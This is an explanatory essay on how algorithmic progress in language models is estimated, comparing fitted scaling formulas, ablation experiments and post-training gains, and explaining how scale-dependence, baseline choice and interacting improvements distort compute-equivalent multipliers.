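Comparing two models from the same developer removes some of the noise. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a rate of about 40x a year. But the newer model also writes much longer answers and costs more to run.

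Scher calls what he measured "catch-up" progress. A developer that is catching up can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and it already knows that the result is possible. A developer at the frontier has neither advantage. Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how well an old method would have performed with today's compute. Nobody ran that experiment at the time, so researchers have to extrapolate.

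### Fitting a formula to many models

A statistical fit uses every model in a dataset instead of only the cheapest. Ho and colleagues took this route in 2024. They took the scaling law for prediction error and let the effective amounts of model size and data grow exponentially with the calendar year. The formula then credits the date, which stands for better algorithms, with whatever improvement size and data can't explain. Leaving out model size and the fixed floor, it reduces to

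ln L = constant − β ln D − g × year

where L is the prediction error, D is the amount of training data, β is the benefit of more data, and g is the yearly improvement with data held fixed. The growth rate of data efficiency is g/β, which is again an improvement in performance divided by a slope.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" fits about 90 versions of its full formula to data on 231 models. The preferred version estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The paper acknowledges that compute and algorithms improved together, which makes it hard for any fit to separate their effects. The fitted rate implies a gain of 22,000x, but the data include no directly observed gain of even 10,000x.

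Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises an objection that a larger dataset of the same kind would not resolve. The formula gives every laboratory the same software quality in a given year, as if Anthropic, xAI and a university department all used their data equally well in 2025. But quality differs between laboratories, and companies decide how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, which distorts the estimate of β.

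The distortion can go either way. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes improvements from the algorithms to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with better algorithms might lead the field with a modest dataset and see no reason to enlarge it, in which case the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

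Whitfill's evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimate algorithmic progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since β is the denominator, their estimate of progress could be too high by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so correcting for it would lengthen a halving time of 8 months to six years and reduce the annual gain from about 3x to 1.12x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

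Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real models' dataset sizes and dates and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. In yearly factors, a true gain of 1.57x appeared as 1.18x or 2.5x. The exact estimates depend on how much he let quality vary between laboratories.

One remedy is to measure the slope only among models that share a training recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes. Each of 179 models first received a capability score based on 38 benchmarks, by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Within the Llama generations, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each e-fold (about 2.7x) increase in compute. Among frontier models, the part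 of the score that compute didn't explain rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so the yearly gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

Restricting the comparison this way leaves very little data for estimating the slope. The estimated gain is 5x a year using the original Llama models, 4x using Llama 2 and 20x using Llama 3.1. The score rose more slowly with compute in the Llama 3.1 generation, and the paper does not explain why. As a check, its appendix also uses the least-compute method, which gives results from 2x to 400x.

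*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill and two colleagues, uses METR's task lengths instead of a benchmark score. It estimates a gain of about 3.5x a year, based on the finding that task length rises with compute at about the same rate in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. The Qwen task lengths are estimated from other benchmarks.

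### Removing components in controlled runs

Experiments avoid Whitfill's objection because the researcher, rather than a company, decides how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training) or the method of encoding word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error on text it hadn't trained on. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x, and together they reduced it by less than 10x.

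This is far less than 22,000x, and the main reason Gundlach and colleagues give is that some gains grow with scale. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, so they had to extrapolate to estimate the gains at the scale of real models.

The method also measures only what an experimenter can cleanly remove. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Gundlach and colleagues took a figure of 2x from other papers. They left out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens because they considered the published estimates too uncertain, and their experiment does not cover post-training.

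In an older study described by Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown measured the gain directly by reimplementing published image classifiers, which are cheap to train. They found that matching the best model of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of 1.7x a year. Nobody has repeated this with seven years' worth of frontier language models, because training each one costs millions of dollars.

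### The published estimates

In February 2026, Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, gathered the available estimates in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates and added his own guess. The table converts them into orders of magnitude (OOMs).

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Interval | OOMs a year | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 0.48 (0.18 to 1.81) | Fitted formula, pre-training only |
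| Scher for MIRI (2025) | 20x | 2x to 200x | 1.30 (0.30 to 2.30) | Least compute for a fixed score, plus judgement |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 2x to 50x | 0.78 (0.30 to 1.70) | Fitted formula, slope from Llama models |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | 3x | 2x to 40x | 0.48 (0.30 to 1.60) | Fitted formula, task length |
| Anson Ho's own guess (2026) | 10x | 2x to 50x | 1.00 (0.30 to 1.70) | Judgement, all training stages |

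Scher's and Ho's own intervals are 80% intervals that express personal belief, and the other three are 95% confidence intervals. Scher's 20x is his overall view after reading the other literature, and it falls between the 16x and 60x that his data gave him. The intervals do not account for errors in the assumptions, such as the one Whitfill identified.

Ho settles on 10x partly because he counts post-training, which the other estimates only partly capture. He doubts it is a coincidence that several approaches all allow for gains of several times a year, and he notes that rates in computer vision and Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x are similar. He also cites a comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. They took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

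The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share some sources of error. Ho co-wrote two of the four, and Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, where Ho works. The direct comparison supports a figure below 10x. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this odd because the two don't look so different as algorithms. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain, but says his guess could easily change.

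Steven Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, argues for a much lower figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, about 600 times as much.

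Byrnes guesses that 6x of this comes from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from using the hardware better and 8x from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, so on his figures the compute requirement fell 40x in seven years, or 1.7x a year. That rate is below the lower end of Ho's interval, but nanochat is a test at GPT-2's small scale and uses little of the recent progress in post-training.

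These figures describe models released by the end of 2025, and the rate may have changed since, because AI now does part of the research. On about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged code that would have taken very high effort, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A year later, they did so on about 8% of working days.

### Gains from post-training

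Pre-training gains can all be measured by prediction error, but post-training techniques aim at particular skills, so their measured gains depend heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues collected results for more than a dozen techniques in 2023 and converted them into compute-equivalent gains. Most were above 5x and many were above 20x. Ho's later summary gives 5x to 30x as the usual range for a single technique. But the same technique could improve results on one test as much as thousands of times more compute would, and not improve them at all on another.

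| Technique | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva: further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | 1,700x on MATH | 5x on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU's science questions |
| InstructGPT: training on human demonstrations and ratings | Over 3,900x at following instructions | None on many language tests |
| Toolformer: learning to use tools | Over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | None on translation |
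| RETRO: looking up similar passages of text | 43x on Wikipedia text | Almost none on two other datasets |

The 1,700x figure shows how a shallow slope can inflate a result. A Minerva model with 8 billion parameters did better on MATH than PaLM 540B, which had used 67 times as much compute, so a gain of more than 67x is well supported. The rest comes from extending PaLM's trend in a straight line beyond the largest model available, on a test where its scores rose only slowly with size. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates are implausibly high. They think the measure has no meaning for tasks that no plain language model can do at all, such as operating software, because no amount of extra pre-training would close the gap.

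Selective reporting further inflates the published numbers. Researchers have reason to report the benchmarks on which their new technique does best, and to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so their estimates have the same bias.

The extra training for these gains typically took less than 1% of the original compute, but some of the techniques required much more compute to use. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and using a second model to choose the best improved performance as much as a more than 26x increase in training compute would, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

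The same problem affects estimates for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain from OpenAI's o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier GPT models against pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. The result was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for several pairs of models across GPQA Diamond, MATH and a set of competition problems called Mock AIME centred on about 10x but ranged from 1x to 100x.

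Each pair of models is partly a guess, since companies don't publish which base model they used. For Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so they could separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would consist of about 3.2x from each. Extended thinking made the model produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so the 3.2x from longer answers requires more compute each time the model is used.

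An error in the other direction could partly offset this. The GPT models behind the curve also benefited from better pre-training algorithms over time, so the curve is steeper than it would be if only compute had increased. On a steeper curve, it takes less extra compute to match o1's score, so Ho and Berg warn that they may be underestimating the gain from reasoning.

### Why a gain on one benchmark is not a general gain

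A model with ten times the pre-training compute tends to improve at almost everything, including mathematics, translation, writing and recalling facts. When Ho and Berg report a 10x gain on science questions, they mean that o1 answers those questions as well as such a model would, not that it would match the larger model on other tasks. OpenAI reportedly found that an early version of o1 brought little improvement in personal writing and editing, and reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, which tests guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined.

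Ho and Berg think the gain is broader than most earlier post-training gains, but the share of real tasks that don't benefit is probably larger than 10%. They point out that benchmarks consist mostly of questions with a definite answer that a computer can check. Developers can train reasoning on such questions by using the check as the reward, but real work more often lacks a clear right answer.

An average over several benchmarks still depends on which tests are chosen. Davidson and colleagues estimated Minerva's gain from training on cleaned scientific text at 1,700x, 67x, 5x and 5x on four benchmarks. The average on a logarithmic scale is 41x, but it falls to 12x without the 1,700x result on MATH. Neither average is the true gain from the training, since the gain on a test of French literature might well be 1x, meaning no improvement.

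Yearly rates also depend on which tasks are tested. The index in Scher's analysis includes many tasks that require a model to use tools and act as an agent, and almost nobody trained models for such tasks in 2023. The older models therefore score worse than they would have if their developers had tried, and part of the measured progress comes from a change in developers' goals. Scher defends including these tasks because they are the ones people now care about. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how cheaply a competitor could soon match today's agents. But a forecaster who adds the resulting 1.2 or 1.8 OOMs a year to the growth in training compute is also assuming that the same rate holds for abilities the index doesn't test.

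## Why a gain depends on compute scale and on the baseline

A forecaster who adds a yearly algorithmic gain to the growth in training compute assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. This is true only if the old and new methods improve with compute at the same rate, so that their lines are parallel on a graph of score against the logarithm of compute. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and a figure such as "3x" describes only one size of training run.

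### A steeper line

In the earlier example, the old method scored 40 points at 10²³ FLOP and gained 10 points for each additional order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. The new method scored 55 at 10²⁴, a gain of 3.2x. Suppose the new method gains 15 points per OOM instead of 10.

| Compute with the new method | Score | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 25 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.32x |
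| 10²³ | 40 | 10²³ | 1x |
| 10²⁴ | 55 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2x |
| 10²⁵ | 70 | 10²⁶ | 10x |

Each OOM of compute now adds half an OOM to the gain. A lab that tested the new method at 10²² FLOP would reject it, because the old method reaches the same score with a third of the compute.

Even "the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which model uses that much compute. If the new model does, the gain is 10x. If the old model does, it scores 60. The new method reaches that score with 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gain is only 4.6x. Gundlach and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing the gain as a function f(C), where C is the old method's compute. A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP matches one trained with the old method on C. The usual multiplier is f(C) at one value of C.

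Most statistical estimates assume the lines are parallel. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues write capability as k × log(compute) + b and assume that progress raises b but not k. They acknowledge that better algorithms could also raise k, which might make compute requirements fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they lacked enough data to test this.

### Transformers against LSTMs

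To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared small Transformers with small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Their LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and their Transformers 1.6 to 29 million. All the models trained on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for each design at a range of sizes. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer, in which they replaced four modern components with older versions.

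They then subtracted 1.9, an estimate of the lowest error any model can reach, from each model's prediction error and fitted a power law in compute to the remainder, the reducible error. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the Transformer's reducible error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%.

This small difference makes the gain grow quickly as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy threshold, a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one of 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, the gap was about 77x. The ratio of the two exponents is 1.39, so each additional OOM of compute spent on the Transformer increases its advantage by 0.39 OOM, or about 2.4x.

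The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes to the Transformer since 2017 give roughly the same gain at every compute scale. Taken literally, though, the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would add about 11% to the gain with every OOM of compute. Switching the optimiser from plain gradient descent to Adam, today's usual choice, also changed the exponent little.

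*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar split among later innovations. Some improved models at every scale tested, while others did not help a small model or made it slightly worse. The innovations in the second group all changed the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another. Small experiments can therefore miss an innovation that helps only large models.

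### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

A rule for dividing compute between model size and data can also bring a gain that depends on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Their rule is named after their model, Chinchilla. Later work traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small test models, uncounted parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up phase at the start of training.

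To calculate the cost of the error, Gundlach and colleagues take Hoffmann's formula for prediction error as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each budget they find the error that results from Kaplan's split, then the smallest budget that reaches the same error with the best split. The ratio of the two budgets is the gain. Their formula for it gives these values:

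| Budget spent by Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 10²¹ | 1.8x |
| 10²² | 3.4x |
| 10²³ | 7.3x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x |
| 10²⁵ | 46x |

Around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules perform equally well, so nobody working at that scale would have noticed a problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this is one reason the correction took until 2022. The other is that finding the error required a series of very expensive training runs.

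If real developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule closely, the table overstates what they lost. Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models nobody knows whether developers did, but GPT-3 certainly departed from the rule. The rule prescribes about 500 billion parameters for a budget of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have wasted a factor of 11 in compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and the waste at that size is about 3x by Hoffmann's formula.

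### Progress that comes from compute

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360x at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. That budget follows the trend for notable models in general, and GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much compute. (The first version of the paper, which older summaries quote, gave a total of 6,930x.) The two changes whose gains depend on scale account for 88% of the OOMs in the revised total. They are the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which alone accounts for 72%, and the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.

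At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same algorithmic innovations might yield a gain of only 20x. Gundlach and colleagues note that this is less than the 32x gain from a decade of Moore's law. A researcher who stayed at that scale would have benefited more from better chips than from better algorithms.

The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1x a year, so a gain that grows with compute also grows over time, even if nobody invents anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018, then only make them bigger. Measured against the LSTM, algorithms seem to improve another tenfold over seven years, or 39% a year, although they haven't changed. In the 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues, this gain would show up as an effect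 of the date and be counted as algorithmic progress.

### The same models against two baselines

Gundlach and colleagues give a sharper example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers in which each model gets more compute than the last and nothing else changes. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but by 0% when it is a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. The yearly improvement is 0% because every model in the series has the same 2x gain over the dense Transformer.

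The 63% roughly matches what the fitted exponents imply. Compute growth of 4.1x a year is 0.61 OOM a year, and each OOM of compute adds 0.28 to 0.39 OOM to the gain, depending on whether one counts the LSTM's compute or the Transformer's. The gain therefore grows 1.5x to 1.7x a year.

Both rates are correct, but they have different uses. A historian can use the rate against LSTMs to work out how much compute the old method would need to keep up, but that rate does not imply any gain for a company that already uses Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that steady progress against a fixed old baseline does not guarantee any progress relative to current models.

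The 0% depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2x advantage. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage grows as a power of compute. They predicted an advantage of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same data. If they are right, the series would improve against dense Transformers too, though the rate would still differ between baselines. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that, because the advantage grows, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress has depended on scale.

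If a new method is very different from today's, the size of a gain in OOMs can depend heavily on which method is the baseline. Suppose one doubling of compute with the new method brought as much improvement as a thousandfold increase does with today's. A gain of two OOMs measured against the new method would then count as about 20 OOMs measured against today's.

### If compute stops growing

Effective compute is a product, so it implies that better algorithms can make up for a lack of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast two formulas. The conventional one is

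capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. For an extreme case of algorithms that favour large scale, they propose

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 under both formulas. Raising A further to 1,000 raises capability to 100,000 under the first formula, but under the second it stays at 10,000 (T²) until someone adds compute. If T then rises to 1,000, both formulas give 1,000,000.

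The two formulas agree as long as compute keeps ahead of algorithms, so a long record of growth in both can't show which formula is correct. They differ when compute stops growing, which matters for predictions of what automated research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues say the LSTM experiments show "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong, but they doubt that the second follows. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more compute. Someone limited to small runs has little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to check that they work. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical bias towards scale would then reflect what researchers were looking for, and a forecast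 that assumed the same bias under fixed compute would be too pessimistic.

Scaling studies have measured how capability responds to more compute, but few experiments show how it responds to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that the two responses are the same. They note that this assumption fails if algorithmic gains depend on scale, but they still use it in their own calculation.

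### How firm the evidence for steeper curves is

The largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula. Gundlach and colleagues report the 3,360x gain for a budget 65,000 times larger, an extrapolation of 4.8 OOMs. The fitted lines match the data closely, but a close fit over a short range is weak evidence that the lines hold far beyond it.

The gap between the exponents is only 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues changed it by 25% in each direction while keeping the prediction at 10¹⁶ FLOP equal to the measured result, and the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or 2.7 to 4.6 OOMs. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, the total ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The first test is fairer because the second also changes the predictions at scales where they had measurements. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total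 in both tests, which makes that conclusion much firmer than the estimate of the total.

A more serious worry is that the LSTMs may be less well tuned than the Transformers. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs. If an LSTM's settings get worse as it grows, its scaling line will be too flat, and the Transformer's gain will seem to rise with scale even if the true gain is constant. They found that a two-layer LSTM performed worse than their single-layer one at every size, but they could not search all the settings at all scales.

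The measured speedup from a new optimiser depends on both the baseline and the size of the model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the standard one. Earlier papers had often reported that newer optimisers were 2x faster than AdamW, but much of that speedup came from poor settings for AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. With careful tuning, the best newer optimisers were 1.4x faster than AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1x faster for models with 1.2 billion.

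The apparent shrinking of the gain with scale could come from the settings, because Wen and colleagues tuned thoroughly only up to about 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for their largest models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings are adjusted correctly for model size. When they were adjusted by a rule that works well for AdamW, the speedup of one of the new optimisers fell below 1.1x at the largest size.

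Even after careful tuning, though, a gain can still depend on scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a refinement to Muon, a newer optimiser. In small models, about 90% of the refinement's reported benefit disappeared once the older version was tuned equally well. The share that remained grew from about 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters rose eightfold.

Gundlach and colleagues' result is about an old LSTM design, and recurrent networks in general need not scale badly. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, reached any given prediction error with less compute than a dense Transformer, across almost five OOMs of compute. Measured against the xLSTM, the dense Transformer therefore has a gain of less than 1x. This doesn't contradict the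 historical claim, since Gundlach and colleagues deliberately chose an LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012.

Gains from training data, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of their experiments, can reverse with scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web archive Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. With little compute, models trained on filtered text did better. With large models and many passes over the data, the unfiltered sample beat all five. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a developer with the full archive, unfiltered text may become the better choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

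Nobody has measured how the gain from post-training varies with compute. Forethought expects the gain from reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward its successes, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

### When no factor exists

If the old method's score levels off, extra compute may not be enough for it to match the new one. Suppose its score approaches 65 points but never reaches it, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance, so it scores 55 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 60 at 10²⁵ and 62.5 at 10²⁶. A new model that scores 60 with 10²⁴ FLOP has a gain of 10x. If it scored 62.5, the gain would be 100x, and at 64.9 it would be more than 4 million. At 65 there is no gain to report, because no amount of compute brings the old method to that score. Gundlach and colleagues call the function undefined there.

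The filtering experiments may contain a real case of a gain that extra compute can't match. Mohri and colleagues compared the best result each dataset could produce, regardless of how much compute it took, by making the models larger and training them longer until the improvement slowed or they ran out. The best model trained on the unfiltered sample reached a prediction error of 3.37, lower than any model trained on the filtered versions. If the filtered versions have really reached their limit, the unfiltered sample has no compute-equivalent gain over them at that level, so its advantage can't be expressed in OOMs or added to the growth in compute.

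Scores at equal compute can still be compared. In the example, a new model that scores 65 with 10²⁴ FLOP is 10 points ahead of the old one, whether or not more compute could raise the old one to 65. Ho and colleagues grouped real models by training compute and measured how much the capability score rose each year within each group. The median was about 0.4 units a year, a little less than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with the fastest growth in those with the least and the most compute, but each group contained only three to ten models.

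## When adding separate estimates gives the wrong total

Even with a definite factor for each of several gains, a forecaster can't be sure that adding their orders of magnitude (OOMs) gives the right total. The sum is valid only if the estimates use the same baseline method, performance measure and scale of compute, and no gain includes part of another. The factors must also multiply, meaning the second improvement saves the same proportion of compute whether or not the developer has already made the first.

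The factors always multiply if researchers measure the improvements in sequence. Let C be the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If a developer adopts improvement A and then B, the total gain is

C(neither) / C(both) = [C(neither) / C(A only)] × [C(A only) / C(both)]

When the second gain is measured against a system that already includes the first, the middle term cancels and the product of the two gains is exact. Published estimates seldom form such a chain. Researchers usually test each improvement on its own, so multiplying the results assumes that the improvements don't affect one another.

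### Improvements that interact

Suppose reaching some score takes 100 units of compute with neither of two improvements, 80 with either one alone, and 25 with both. The combined gain is 4x, but testing the improvements separately gives different totals.

| Test | Gain from A | Gain from B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each one to the old system | 1.25x | 1.25x | 1.6x |
| Remove each one from the new system | 3.2x | 3.2x | 10.2x |
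| Adopt A, then B | 1.25x | 3.2x | 4x |

Adding A and B one at a time understates the total and removing them one at a time overstates it, each by a factor of 2.56, because A and B work best together. If they did the same job, so that a developer with one had little use for the other, adding would overstate the total and removing would understate it.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their removal tests on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then compared the product of the separate gains with a test of several changes at once. The two largest separate gains were 1.87x, from moving a normalisation step, and 1.44x, from a newer way of encoding word order. All the separate gains multiplied to 3.55x, but the Retro Transformer, which has four older components at once, needed only 1.33x as much compute as the modern transformer. When they made the same comparison starting from the LSTM, the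 product was 21.7x (1.34 OOM) and the measured gain was 7.9x (0.90 OOM).

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Someone who swapped old parts into a modern car one by one would therefore overestimate how much of the performance gap between the two cars each part accounts for.

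The two comparisons are less independent than they look. Dividing the four small changes out of both LSTM figures leaves about 6x in each case for the move from the LSTM to the older transformer, so the whole shortfall comes from those four changes. The direction of the error is better established than its size, which depends partly on the method. The 1.33x comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7x, according to a footnote, and that is much closer to 3.55x. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also found a larger joint gain, of up to 3.5x, for a different set of changes that helped at every scale it tested.

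The correction affects the totals that forecasters quote. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total of 3,360x after scaling down the small gains, and it would have been about 9,000x without that adjustment.

Patel and Han ran a similar check on much broader changes in their comparison of the gains from training data and model design, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to a far larger one filtered by a trained classifier. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Prediction error would not have worked as a measure because it depends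 on the text the model has to predict.

The separate gains of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from recipes multiply to 44x, or 1.65 OOMs. Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. That joint gain was 1.57x a year, or 15x (1.18 OOMs) over six years. The error range of 1.49x to 1.65x a year gives 11x to 20x over the same period, so even the top of the range is less than half of 44x.

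They also report that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. At a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. This doesn't contradict the above, because gains in points can add even when gains in OOMs don't. Suppose the old recipe on old data scores 35 at 10^17.5 FLOP, 40 at 10¹⁸ and 45 at 10¹⁹, so each further OOM adds fewer points. Suppose also that better data and a better recipe each add 5 points at every budget, and together add exactly 10.

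| Change | Compute needed to score 45 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10¹⁹ | 1x |
| Better data | 10¹⁸ | 10x |
| Better recipe | 10¹⁸ | 10x |
| Both | 10^17.5 | 32x |

The score gains add exactly, but the joint gain is 32x instead of 100x because the second 5 points lie on a steeper part of the curve, where they take less compute to gain. The OOMs would add only if the score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Interaction between recipe and data may also explain some of the gap. The formula leaves 12% of the variation unexplained, which includes both interaction and noise, and it can fit a grid of 49 combinations well on average while fitting the pairing of the newest recipe with the newest data poorly.

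The shortfall also affects data's share of the progress. The 66% figure is its share of the sum of the separate gains, which is larger than the joint total. If both gains were measured from the 2019 pair, data accounts for 92% of the joint total when the developer improves data first and 52% when the developer improves the recipe first.

### Counting the same gain twice

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of compute from the total improvement and calling the rest algorithmic. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that much of the remainder comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference to data that developers wrote or selected to match the tasks used to judge models. He also notes that Scale AI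 and Surge AI, which sell training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence and suggests an experiment that would train old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han's grid comes close to this experiment and supports his view, though only at small scale and with public recipes. In Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, Anson Ho leans toward the same view but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

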